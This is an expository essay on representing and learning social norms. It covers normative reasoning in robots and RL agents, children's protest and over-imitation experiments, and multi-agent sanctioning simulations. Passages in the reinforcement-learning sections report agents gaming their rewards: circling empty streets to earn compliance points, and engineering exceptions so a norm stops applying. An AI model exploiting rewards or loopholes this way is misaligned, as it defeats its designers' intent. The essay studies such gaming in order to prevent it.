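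Norms also vary in prevalence. For the eight norms that people mentioned most often in each scene, Malle and colleagues report prevalence rates from 94% for the first to 21% for the eighth. These percentages appear to measure how many respondents named a norm rather than how many people follow it. Everyone in a town may know that cyclists must keep off the pavement, even if half of them cycle there.

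Malle and colleagues accept that a behaviour's prevalence can differ from the demand for it. When norms change, people may go on demanding a behaviour that fewer and fewer of them practise, and a behaviour that brings its own benefits may be common although nobody demands it much. To represent both prevalence and demand in the notation, they cite a proposal that treats prevalence as the uncertainty about the value of 𝔻, expressed as a confidence interval. A norm that nearly everyone follows would have a narrow interval, and one that many people ignore would have a wide interval.

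Representing a norm with a confidence interval is compact, but it merges how often people follow the norm with how much the robot has observed, and the robot has to distinguish the two. The interval normally narrows as observations accumulate, but the share of cyclists who keep off the pavement may stay at 50% however many of them the robot watches. If the interval is wide, the robot cannot tell whether people often break the rule or whether it has seen only a few cyclists.

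The middle of the scale is also ambiguous. A value of 0.5 could mean that everyone regards an action as optional, or that half the community requires it and the other half forbids it. A visitor can act either way in the first community, but will offend somebody in the second whatever they do. The robot might also enter 0.5 because it doesn't know how the community regards the action. The upper half of the scale has no separate place for actions that people admire but don't demand. Someone who gives up their place in line to a parent with a crying baby earns praise, but nobody would have reproached them for staying put. A value of 0.7 would make this look like a weak duty.

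These points are compatible with grading demand, but they suggest storing the type, the strength of the demand, the prevalence and the robot's confidence in each as separate entries.

### Learning from what people say

A record of a norm also needs good reasons behind it, because a system can easily label an action "required" without them. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little describe an agent that watches shoppers in a simulated supermarket and stores entries of the form O(a, s, t), meaning that action a is obligatory in situation s during task t. If all the shoppers it has seen in a situation take the same action, it records that action as obligatory. If they differ, it records all the actions they took as permitted. It treats any action it has never seen as forbidden until it learns otherwise.

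This cautious rule lets the agent learn its shopping task quickly without breaking the supermarket's norms. But if the first ten customers at an ice-cream stand all ordered vanilla, the same rule would lead the agent to treat ordering vanilla as compulsory. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that what their agent takes to be obligatory may simply be "the best actions". The agent represents what it learns in the format of norms, but what it represents can still be habits or desires, for the reasons Malle and colleagues gave in 2019.

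*A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) starts from people's testimony about what one should or shouldn't do. Olson defines a norm as an evaluative judgement of a behaviour, possibly in a context, so a person can believe in a norm that hardly anyone follows. The first of the theory's three parts works out what one speaker believes from a series of statements that may conflict, such as "no food on the beach" and later "you can eat ice cream here". Olson's calculus is defeasible, meaning a new statement can overturn an earlier conclusion without making the set of beliefs contradictory.

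The second part infers what a population believes from what its members say, allowing for ambiguous statements and unreliable speakers. It builds on the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, which lets an observer assign some weight to "I don't know" instead of dividing it all among specific answers. Suppose a robot considers each passer-by 60% reliable. When one says that queueing is required, the robot puts 0.6 on "required" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. If a second passer-by independently agrees, the uncommitted weight falls to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the weight on "required" rises to 0.84.

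If the second passer-by says that queueing is forbidden, 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the weight falls on a contradiction. Dempster's original rule discards that weight and rescales the rest, which leaves the robot with 0.375 on "required", 0.375 on "forbidden" and 0.25 uncommitted. A robot that had heard nothing would have all its weight uncommitted. On the scale from 0 to 1, both robots might have recorded 0.5. Olson uses a modified version of Dempster's rule, but the advantage of distinguishing disagreement from ignorance comes from the basic idea.

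The third part of the theory is a moral check that a norm must pass before the agent adopts it. Olson argues that a system which learns norms purely from evidence will be ethical only if it happens to learn from ethical people. A robot could represent a cruel community's norms with perfect accuracy, and we would want it to know those norms without following them. To do so, the robot needs to record what the community demands separately from what it has itself accepted.

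### When norms conflict

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, define a conflict between φ and ψ as a situation in which both are obligatory but they are not possible together:

Conflict(φ, ψ) ↔ Oφ ∧ Oψ ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ)

Here O means "it is obligatory that" and ◇ means "it is possible that". Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, is poorly suited to such situations. In its standard form, if φ and ψ are each obligatory, then doing both is obligatory. Since doing both is impossible, and anything follows from an impossibility, everything becomes obligatory. Logicians call this normative explosion. A robot that reasoned this way would conclude from one conflict between queueing and first aid that it must also throw away its ice cream.

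Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid the explosion by letting a robot suspend a norm for a while at a cost. They represent each norm as a pair ⟨w, φ⟩, where w is a positive weight and φ is a formula in linear temporal logic. This logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic, such as G for "always from now on", F for "at some point" and U for "until". Their example is a vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms:

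| Norm | Formula, slightly simplified | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
| Do not get damaged | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them come to harm | G ¬injured(x), for every person x | 40,000 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | G (¬talk U ¬talking(h)), for every person h | 5 |

At every time step the robot chooses an ordinary action, such as moving or vacuuming, and decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. Suspending a norm adds a penalty of w for that step, while keeping it adds none. The algorithm that tracks whether the robot is obeying a norm ignores what happens during steps when that norm is suspended. Each step of delay multiplies a penalty by the discount factor γ. The robot looks for the course of action with the lowest total penalty.

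Now suppose a woman in the hall is talking on the phone and walking towards the kitchen, where there is broken glass on the floor. Warning her would make it safe for her to go in, but the robot would have to interrupt her, at a cost of 5. The kitchen is dirty whatever the robot says, so the first norm adds the same cost to both options. If the robot keeps quiet and she cuts her foot at the next time step, it has to suspend the third norm at a cost of 0.9 × 40,000 = 36,000, taking γ to be 0.9. The robot should therefore interrupt her if the chance of an injury is greater than 5 in 36,000, or 1 in 7,200. The norm against interrupting is back in force after one time step, so the warning doesn't justify further conversation. If she is certain to finish her call before she reaches the kitchen, the robot can wait until the call ends and warn her at no cost.

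Adding up weighted penalties can also lead to odd results. Suppose that cleaning up some dirt would damage the robot, which carries a one-time penalty of about 200. Leaving the dirt there forever carries a penalty of 1 per step, which adds up to 1 / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 this is 10, and the robot leaves the dirt alone. With γ = 0.999 it is 1,000, and the robot cleans the floor and damages itself. The weights are the same in both cases, so they don't by themselves determine which norm prevails. A strict ranking, in which no number of minor breaches outweighs a major one, would avoid this, but it would also forbid the robot to accept even the tiniest risk of a scratch to keep a whole house clean.

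In the 2017 method, designers have to supply both the norms and their weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz's later *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* learns the weights from demonstrations, by looking for weights that would make the robot behave as the demonstrator did. Neufeld's *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024) points out that the original method deals with conflict but does not mention permissions or contrary-to-duty obligations, which are duties that arise when another duty has been broken. Traffic rules contain many contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, a driver should keep ten metres from the car behind, and a driver who has failed to do so should slow down to make more room ahead.

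### Why a norm should be separate from the robot's reward

A penalty of 5 for interrupting someone is mathematically a negative reward. One reason to give the robot norms as well as rewards is that it can then keep a separate account for each norm. If it suspends the fourth norm to follow the third, it can tell the woman on the phone why it interrupted her, which it could not do if it had only the total. The formulas can also refer to the past and the future. *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (2018) notes that reward functions learned from behaviour may be unable to represent norms with a complex structure in time. For example, whether someone may walk out of a shop with a litre of milk depends on whether they paid for it a few minutes earlier.

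A further problem arises in reinforcement learning when designers reward an agent for complying. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) describes work by Emery Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni and Radu Florin Tulcan on "restraining bolts". The original restraining bolt, by Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues, gives an agent an extra reward whenever its behaviour satisfies a rule. Because a conditional is true whenever its first half is false, a car satisfies the rule "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop", and earns the reward, whenever no pedestrians are there.

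Suppose the car gets 10 points for reaching its destination and 1 point for each step in which it satisfies the rule. If it drives there directly in 20 steps, it earns 30 points. If it circles through empty streets for 100 steps, it earns 100 points without reaching its destination. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan call this procrastination, and show that in some scenarios an agent will either procrastinate or ignore the norm, whatever rewards the designer chooses. Their normative restraining bolts punish violations instead of rewarding compliance, so the car earns nothing for circling through empty streets.

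The 2025 version treats each norm as a separate objective and ranks the norms. An algorithm then calculates how large the punishments must be so that an agent that learns optimal behaviour breaks the norms as little as possible, starting with the most important. In one test, an agent in a grid world had to stay out of dangerous areas and reach a market by a deadline, with the deadline ranked higher. It crossed one dangerous area because there was no other way out of its starting position. Later it went around another, even though it could have collected more resources by crossing it. An agent that only added up rewards might have crossed the second area as well, if the resources were worth enough. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) combines normative restraining bolts with deep neural networks to use them in larger environments.

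An agent that is punished for violating a norm can still arrange for the norm not to apply. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance. In a "vegan" version of the video game Pac-Man, for example, the player may not eat ghosts, except in self-defence when next to an orange one. Since eating ghosts still earns points, the agent has a reason to seek out orange ghosts. People do similar things, and Alcaraz attributes part of the rise in dog adoptions during the Covid-19 lockdowns to people who wanted to be allowed outside.

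An agent that avoids a norm in this way may have represented it perfectly, including the exception, but it uses this knowledge to get more reward. To prevent this, Alcaraz has the agent track whether it brought about the exception itself. The agent counts as responsible for the exception if another available action would have made it less likely. It then chooses its actions by a strict order of priorities. In one version, it first minimises violations, then breaches excused by exceptions it brought about. Next it tries to reach its goals, then minimises the remaining breaches, and considers its reward last.

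Alcaraz tested this on six small, fully predictable examples. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is late. The policy that earned the most reward waited at the stop to pick up extra passengers and then sped. All three of Alcaraz's methods made the tram leave on time. The reward-maximising policy behaved correctly in one of the six examples, while the three methods did so in four, five and six.

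"Correctly" here means by Alcaraz's own definition of norm avoidance, and one of the six cases is disputable. In it, an agent may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has taken less than its best share from a common pool. The agent takes less in order to help its neighbours, then uses the exception. Alcaraz thinks this should be allowed because the agent had a good reason for taking less, and recommends one of the other methods to anyone who disagrees. So even in a world with a handful of states, deciding whether someone has dodged a norm may require a view of what counts as a legitimate reason.

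### Norms that people cannot state

All of these proposals store norms in an explicit form. The main objection is that people follow many norms without being able to say what they are, so perhaps a robot doesn't need an explicit form either. Most adults know when someone is standing too close to them in conversation, but few could give the right distance, let alone how it changes between a colleague, a cousin and a stranger in a lift.

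In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) build this into a general theory, which they first set out in 2024. They model a person as something like a large language model, which acts by continuing a pattern, in effect answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" Explicit norms, such as laws, are norms people can put into words, and they influence behaviour when a person recalls and attends to them. Implicit norms are in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and they influence behaviour without the person noticing. An explicit norm can become implicit through repetition. When the two kinds conflict, Leibo and colleagues expect the implicit norm to prevail usually, because arguments do little to change it.

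In one experiment, people made moral judgements while their minds were busy with another task. Their judgements stayed the same, but their rationalisations disappeared. This suggests that people often judge first and find the reasons afterwards. But reasons may still have been involved when they learned the norm, perhaps decades earlier.

On this theory, a behaviour is normative if a "generically conventional" pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. "Conventional" means that people sanction as they do because others have done so before, and "generically" means that the pattern holds among strangers, not just within a family. The definition doesn't require anyone to have stored a rule. It also treats a sanction as a piece of information, rather than as a quantity of reward or punishment, as it is for a reinforcement learner. If someone remarks to a friend that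 the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister suffers nothing, but the friend learns what people expect of prime ministers.

A supporter of explicit representations can reply that criticising a violation requires some content, even if the critic cannot put it into words. To object that a stranger in a full lift is standing too close, a person must distinguish too close from close enough, take the crowding into account, and treat the closeness as something the stranger ought not to do. That involves an action, a context and a type. Leibo and colleagues do not deny this, and write that "it is the individuals who represent, remember, and apply norms", but they dispute that the content must take the form of a sentence.

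However, the reply does not establish as much as Malle and colleagues require. A parrot could learn to squawk "get in line!" whenever someone pushes in. It would distinguish violations from compliance, and might even stop people pushing in, but it need not know that anyone demands this. A better test would be whether the critic's behaviour depends on the community's demand. A person who learns that local people like to stand close will usually stop taking offence, even if they still feel uncomfortable and can't say what the right distance is. Someone who passes this test has represented a norm in every sense that matters for getting along with people, except that they can't explain it.

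Conflicts between norms are harder to handle without explicit content. Scheutz and Little repeat the 2019 objection that a system without explicit norms cannot represent a conflict. Leibo and colleagues partly answer this objection. When two incompatible continuations are both likely, the network's predictions are spread out, and they think people experience this as a sense of conflict. But the predictions are equally spread out when someone can't decide between vanilla and chocolate. To distinguish a dilemma from a toss-up, the system also needs information about what is wrong with each option.

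The theory also begins with people who have already absorbed a culture, and Leibo and colleagues say that it explains less about how they absorbed it. A language model's training text includes many explicit statements of norms, so a model that behaves well without consulting a rule may do so because it once learned the rule from text. For a robot, much of the record in the table could therefore be implicit, as long as people can still access the parts they need. Someone who wants the robot to stop enforcing an old rule, or wants to know why it pushed past them, needs something they can question and correct.

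### The spirit of a norm

Explicit norms have the opposite weakness, because people can state them but the statement seldom captures everything they want. If thirty friends send one person to hold a place for all of them in the queue at an ice-cream stand, nobody has broken the rule against pushing in, but the people behind them will still be angry. Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that a rigid interpretation of a norm often misses its spirit, and that a robot that deals with people can go wrong if it doesn't grasp that spirit. They consider data-driven methods such as reinforcement learning inadequate for this on their own, and want to combine them with common-sense inference.

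A representation of a norm could include the norm's purpose. If a robot has stored that queueing is meant to serve people in the order in which they arrive, it can work out that thirty friends who join one person near the front are cheating, even if no rule mentions them. It can also work out why nobody minds when a customer comes back to the counter for a spoon. But a purpose is harder to learn than a rule. People who agree that one must queue may disagree about whether the aim is fairness, speed or keeping the peace, and therefore about whether someone should be allowed to pay for a place near the front.

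## What experiments with children show about imitation and norm learning

Children begin to follow norms long before they can explain them, so psychologists cannot simply ask small children what is required. Watching whether a child conforms is not enough either, since a two-year-old in a queue may just be copying the person in front.

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, argue that a child can copy an action, and even expect others to do the same, while only keeping track of how things are usually done. They therefore measured protest. A child who objects when somebody else does the action differently seems to hold that person to a standard. Protest is most informative when the breach doesn't affect the child. As the review *The emergence of human prosociality* points out, people may follow a norm only to avoid sanctions, but that motive doesn't explain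 why an unaffected bystander would step in.

### A puppet that gets the game wrong

In the first experiment by Rakoczy and colleagues, 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds learned simple games. One of them, "daxing", used a board with a gutter at one end. An adult made a bat from two pieces of wood and used it to push a block along the board into the gutter. The adult also tipped the board so that the block slid in. In the experimental condition, the adult called the first action daxing and treated the second as a mistake. In the control condition, the adult presented both as things one could do. A second experimenter then brought in a hand puppet, Max, who announced either "I'm gonna dax now!" or "I'm gonna show you something!" and tipped the board.

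Rakoczy and colleagues distinguished normative protest, such as "It does not go like this!", from imperative protest, such as "Take the stick!" A command may express only what the child wants to see. But if children give more commands when an action is a mistake than when the same action isn't, liking or disliking the action can't be their only reason for giving them.

The three-year-olds made more normative protests when tipping the board was a mistake than when it was not. The two-year-olds showed this difference only when commands also counted as protests.

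A second experiment, with 24 three-year-olds, tested whether children understand that a rule applies only in its context. The children learned a game with building blocks. The puppet then announced either that it would join the game or that it would rather build, and in both cases it ignored the game and built something. The children often protested if it had said it would join, and hardly ever otherwise. In a simpler version, 24 two-year-olds showed a similar pattern, but they only gave commands and used no normative words.

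A child who keeps quiet may still have noticed the mistake. Children who had helped or corrected the puppet more during the warm-up also protested more in the tests, so the experiments partly measured how willing children were to interfere at all.

### One action with a piece of rubbish

The adults in these games had practically told the children that there was a right way to play. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) removed such hints in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*. They ran two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds divided equally among three conditions.

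In the second experiment, an adult found some junk on the child's chair and put it into a rubbish bag. Later an adult took out objects such as a hooked branch and a piece of bark, laughed at them, and used the branch to pull the bark closer. In one condition she demonstrated this to the child. In the second, a stranger at a separate table did it on purpose without involving the child, and in the third the stranger did it by accident. The puppet, which had been "asleep", then moved the bark with the branch in a slightly different way. The first experiment was similar, but the objects came from the adult's own bag and some of the tools looked as if they had a purpose.

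Each child had four trials. The average number of trials in which a child protested was as follows:

| | Demonstrated to the child | Done on purpose by a stranger | Done by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from the adult's own bag | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Junk from a rubbish bag | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

In both experiments, the children protested significantly more after intentional actions than after accidents, and whether the adult had been teaching them made no significant difference. No norm about moving bark existed, so the children who protested had mistaken a behaviour for a norm. Some did so after seeing only one person use a branch once, whereas the imaginary observer was still undecided after watching ten customers queue.

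But the children usually let the puppet carry on. With the junk, they protested in roughly 13 of 64 trials after the stranger's intentional action, compared with 3 of 64 after the accident. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some children were too shy to protest, and report similar rates in other studies, including some in which adults presented the action as a norm. They also do not think that children see a norm behind every intentional action. The actions in the experiment had no obvious purpose, so the children may have thought that the movement itself was the point.

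In *Eighteen‐Month‐Old Infants Correct Non‐Conforming Actions by Others*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019) taught even younger children a simple game-like action, and the toddlers corrected people who did something else. The researchers interpret these corrections as enforcing how "we" do things within a small group, before children come to see norms as impersonal.

Children also learn from seeing others enforce a norm. In *From imitation to implementation*, a study of 120 children, two- and three-year-olds protested more against an action if they had seen an adult object to it than if they had only seen a demonstration. It didn't matter whether the adult had corrected the child or somebody else. Only the three-year-olds enforced the norm against a new action. So sanctions add to what children learn by watching, although the children in the rubbish-bag experiment inferred a norm without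 any.

### From "they do" to "they should"

*So It Is, So It Shall Be* (Roberts, Gelman and Ho, 2017) examined what children make of a regularity in a whole group, rather than a single action. Children aged 4 to 13 and adults heard about two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, who differed in harmless ways, such as which berries they ate. They then judged individuals, such as a Hibble who ate the Glerks' berries. Children disapproved of such individuals, but older children disapproved less. This held whether the two groups competed or cooperated.

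Adults did not judge this way, according to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*. Children also became more tolerant when the researchers introduced the characters as individuals ("This one listens to this kind of music") instead of as members of a group, the Hibbles. That suggests the children's disapproval depended on thinking of the behaviour as belonging to a group, not merely on having seen it before.

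However, the disapproval may not concern norms at all. In *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development*, which had 747 participants, children aged four to nine said it was wrong for a member of an unfamiliar group of people or kind of animal to behave differently from the others. No community requires an animal to eat what others of its species eat, so by "wrong" these children may have meant something closer to "not typical of its kind".

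Tworek and Cimpian (2016) attribute the step from "is" to "ought" to the way people explain regularities. People tend to explain a custom by the nature of the things involved, for example by saying that people give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful. That makes it easy to conclude that giving roses is good. Five studies with 629 children and adults supported this account. Adults may know not to scold a Hibble, but they too tend to see what is typical as right.

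Telling children that a behaviour is common can also influence what they think others approve of, as two preregistered studies of 234 six- to nine-year-olds found in *Descriptive norms influence children's injunctive and moral norm beliefs*. When a group's actions conflicted with what it approved of, children in *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* were more inclined to copy the actions. To separate the two influences, though, the experiment had to show a group that approved of something it didn't do, which children may well find puzzling.

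### Why children copy pointless steps

Over-imitation means copying actions that neither the task nor any enforced rule requires. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten first observed it using a transparent puzzle box with a reward inside. Three- and four-year-olds repeated steps that visibly did nothing to get the reward out. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* recounts that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skip such steps, but that human adults over-imitate too.

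Psychologists have offered several explanations:

- children assume that everything an adult does on purpose is causally necessary;
- they want to bond with the adult or be like the adult;
- they think this is how one ought to do it;
- they take the odd movement itself to be the adult's goal, an account that *The role of context in "overimitation"* defends.

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) illustrate the norm account with football. Kicking the ball may not be causally necessary to get it into a goal, but a player who carries it there isn't playing football. A child might likewise see a pointless tap on a box as part of the activity. If so, the child should think that everyone ought to tap the box and that anyone who doesn't has made a mistake (Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy 2018).

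Children's protest is consistent with both the norm account and the causal one, because a child who believes that the tap opens the box would also object if somebody left it out. The 2013 experiment therefore varied whether the demonstration emphasised the goal or the method. This emphasis should make no difference if children are simply mistaken about how the box works, but the results favoured the norm account.

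Ben Kenward and colleagues argued in 2011 that norm learning explains over-imitation better than mistaken causal beliefs do. A 2012 follow-up by Kenward, summarised in *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015), makes the protests harder to interpret. Three- to five-year-olds watched a puppet handle toy jewels. They objected more when it polished a jewel with a black marker than when it sorted the jewels by the wrong colour or left out an unnecessary knock. The children criticised foolishness, as the fielders in cricket do when they reproach a teammate for bad tactics, and they criticised it more than breaches of rules.

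Children don't copy everything they see. In a 2016 experiment by Keupp, Behne, Rakoczy and two co-authors, preschoolers copied irrelevant actions less when copying had a material cost. In *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds*, an adult demonstrated a punishment on a doll that had done nothing wrong. The children were willing to copy the punishment but usually changed the target.

Who demonstrates an action sometimes affects whether children copy it. In the dual-process study, 89 preschoolers saw a model who had either helped or harmed somebody. They copied both equally at first, and preferred the helpful one only once they knew there was more than one way to solve the task. This suggests that children tend to copy first, and let other considerations influence them when they see an alternative.

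Other evidence suggests that copying is fairly indiscriminate. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports that both children and adults copied irrelevant actions at high rates, even though they didn't know that they were in an experiment and had no social interaction with the model. A wish to please the model can hardly explain this. A belief in a norm could, but so could a policy of copying everything now and dropping the useless parts later. Selective copying therefore shows that other considerations can override over-imitation, but not that children who over-imitate are following what they take to be a norm.

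### What a protest may mean

Brandl and colleagues list three other reasons why a child might correct the puppet. The child may be defending the authority of the adult who introduced the game, helping a puppet that seems unable to play it, or objecting because the puppet said one thing and did another. All three could have played a part in the experiments with daxing. The third is a particular problem for the version with building blocks, because the puppet's announcement was the only difference between the conditions.

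The rubbish-bag experiment avoids that problem, because the puppet never said how it would move the bark. Brandl and colleagues see none of the three problems in an experiment on property by Federico Rossano and colleagues, which found that children partly understand the normative side of ownership by about the age of three.

Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, provide some evidence against the explanation by authority. They invited 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a pretend tea party and first found out what each child preferred. The children were more likely to give up their own choice for a norm than for another person's preference. This difference would be hard to explain if they had only wanted to please somebody.

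A more radical objection is that the children may just be surprised. Cecilia Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, suggests that a child expects to see the familiar action, dislikes seeing something else, and tries to restore what is familiar. By the age of 18 to 36 months, some children have learned that "No!" and "must" are "pushy words" that get other people to change what they are doing. On this view, a three-year-old can say "must" without thinking about what a group requires. Heyes thinks this explanation is more likely than a real grasp of norms, because the children saw one person do something once and had no evidence that anyone else did it or approved of it.

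The building-block experiment counts against the simplest form of this explanation. The children had seen building with blocks before, and the puppet built in both conditions, but the children protested only when it had said it would play the game. However, the announcement also created an expectation, so surprise could still explain the protest. The rubbish-bag experiment has no announcement, but the puppet's movement was less familiar than the adult's. The accident only partly controls for familiarity, because a child who has seen an accident has little reason to expect it again. Heyes proposes a direct test, in which children would be equally familiar with the "right" and "wrong" actions before the puppet performed either.

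Even if the children understood that the puppet had broken a rule, that rule may not have been a social norm. According to *Developing an understanding of social norms and games*, the rules that define a game are different from social norms, so experiments with such games reveal little about how children learn social norms. Someone who says "I'm daxing" while building a tower has got daxing wrong, but doesn't necessarily owe it to anyone to dax. The objection is weaker against the experiments on property and punishment, where the rules protect other people.

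Rakoczy and Schmidt and their colleagues recruited children from German daycare centres, which limits how far one can generalise from the children's protests. Researchers have found over-imitation in several cultures, but children's norms diverge as they grow up. According to *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, a study from the Congo Basin, differences between societies in how children share begin to increase at around age seven to ten. The study also cites an experiment in which German six- to nine-year-olds who were told they could share as they thought they *ought* to were more likely to share than those who were told they could share as they *wished*.

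## Simulated agents that learn from sanctions or from watching others

Psychologists cannot reconstruct what a three-year-old learned from years of praise and scolding before an experiment. In a simulation, researchers decide which rules are in force and can record everything the agents see and do. Some simulated agents store only behaviour, while others keep a list of rules, so researchers can examine how much an explicit record of norms helps.

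### A poisonous berry and a silly rule

In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) put eight agents at a time into a grid world with plenty of berries in 24 colours. Each agent was a neural network that saw only the pixels around it and learned by reinforcement. Every berry was worth 4 points, but pink ones were poisonous. The poison reduced the value of all further berries to 1 point, but it took effect only after 100 time steps, so an agent could hardly work out which berry had harmed it.

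The agents could also punish each other with a beam, which cost the user 20 points and the target 35. Köster and colleagues compared three sets of rules:

- **No rules.** Nothing was taboo, and punishing never paid.
- **An important rule.** An agent that ate a pink berry changed colour. The others could see this mark, but the agent itself could not. Whoever hit a marked agent received 35 points, a net gain of 15, and the mark disappeared.
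- **An important rule and a silly rule.** Eating a harmless green berry led to the same mark and the same punishment. A silly rule is an enforced rule whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare.

Agents without rules never learned to avoid the poison, but agents with a taboo learned in stages. They soon stopped hitting unmarked agents, since those hits only lost them points. Then they got better at catching marked ones, and once punishment had become reliable, they ate fewer taboo berries.

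The silly rule made this process faster. At first the agents with two taboos ate more taboo berries and punished each other more than the agents with one, as expected with twice as many forbidden colours. Both numbers then fell more steeply, and eventually the agents with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total. They also spent less time poisoned. However, they earned more points overall only in the middle stages of training. A silly rule also has drawbacks, since every successful punishment loses the group 20 points and everyone has to pass up a harmless berry.

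Köster and colleagues attribute the silly rule's benefit to the extra practice at punishing that its breaches provide. An agent punishes in the same way whichever berry the other has eaten, by spotting the mark, chasing the other agent and aiming, but it has to learn to avoid each forbidden colour separately. When agents punish quickly and reliably, every taboo becomes easier to learn, including the one on the poisonous berry. In line with this, among populations with one taboo, those that punished more early in training spent less time poisoned later (r = −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker (r = −0.5) and just missed statistical significance.

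An earlier version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), varied the number of berry types and the delay of the poison. The silly rule tended to help more when the poison was harder to identify, though the benefit did not grow steadily. The paper also describes a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019, in which silly rules give members more chances to see whether the group still enforces its rules, and therefore whether it is worth staying. This explanation, about learning how much punishment to expect, is compatible with the first, which is about learning how to punish.

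People often can't tell important rules from silly ones either. Köster and colleagues mention that some Latin American groups add a handful of ash to the pot when cooking maize. The cooks usually explain this as tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. A child who over-imitates will be healthier for copying the ash, even while copying any useless steps too.

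### What the trained networks know

To find out what individual agents had learned, Köster and colleagues switched off learning and put each agent alone in a room with a single object. Agents trained with the silly rule still avoided the green berry, although it was harmless and no other agent was there to punish them.

Although this looks like the earlier case of a forbidden berry whose stored value no longer fits when nobody is there to punish, it may have been a sensible response to what the agents knew. They could see only part of the world in training, and a marked agent stayed marked until somebody hit it, so a berry eaten in private could still lead to punishment later. The test shows that the agents had learned a robust response to the berry itself, but not whether anything in the network represents the berry as forbidden.

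Köster and colleagues make no such claim, and write that their agents "lack any 'mental' models of rules, violations, or punishment". An agent that has not learned what the poison does cannot tell the important rule from the silly one. The agents that enforce the rules don't need to mind a violation either, because they get 15 points for punishing it. If the designers had rewarded them for hitting agents that had *not* eaten a pink berry, the agents would presumably have learned to do that.

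Those who define norms by behaviour can accept all this. The 2020 version follows Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast in treating a norm as part of a social order that classifies some actions as punishable and penalises those who take them. Members comply simply by avoiding those actions. By this definition, the berry world has norms, and researchers can study their effects without asking what the agents understand. The objection by Malle and colleagues concerns the individual agent, which could not tell a visitor that pink berries are forbidden, or that green ones are forbidden for no good reason.

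### A separate record of what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave each agent a second neural network, a classifier that predicts whether the group would disapprove of what the agent sees. The agents learn of every sanction in their world, as if through gossip or a shared database. Whenever one agent has another within range of its sanctioning beam, the classifier gets a training example, labelled as disapproval if the beam hits and as approval if the agent doesn't fire.

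The agents also have a built-in motive to side with the group. Let Ψ(o) be the classifier's estimate of the probability of disapproval, given the agent's observation o. An agent that fires its beam receives an additional reward of

- +α if Ψ(o) ≥ 0.5, and
- −β if Ψ(o) < 0.5.

An agent that doesn't fire gets neither the reward nor the penalty. In the main experiments β was twice α, so the penalty for firing against the group's judgement was larger than the reward for firing in line with it. Nobody decided in advance which behaviour the group would punish, unlike in the pink berry world.

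One of the two test worlds contained red, green and blue berries, and each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered. The agents therefore did best if they all planted the same colour. Half of them got twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half got twice as much from green. Each agent was also tempted to eat while others did the planting. An agent took on the colour it had last planted and tended to turn grey after eating, so the others could recognise shirkers.

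Over 20 training runs, groups with the classifier agreed on a colour more often and earned more than groups without it. Both kinds of group punished about as much in total, so the improvement must have come from changes in how the agents used the beam. Some groups settled on blue, a colour that none of the agents preferred. If the agents happened to plant blue early on and to punish those who planted nothing, the classifier learned to label blue as approved, and the group kept planting it.

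These agents can partly separate norms from preferences. An agent that prefers red can store its preference in one place and the group's disapproval of red in another, which a single table of values cannot do. But the classifier's record of disapproval may contain more than norms, because the agents also fire at each other to get at the berries. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the classifier first learned a pattern as simple as hitting an agent that might compete for a berry in view. A hit meant to remove a competitor would then count as evidence that the other agent did something wrong.

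Vinitsky and colleagues discuss a similar ambiguity in traffic, where drivers honk both to admonish each other and to warn of danger. They argue that a driver may feel punished by a honk whatever its purpose, and that the overall pattern of honking is what shapes how people drive. This argument works well for explaining behaviour but is less helpful to a newcomer who wants to know what they did wrong.

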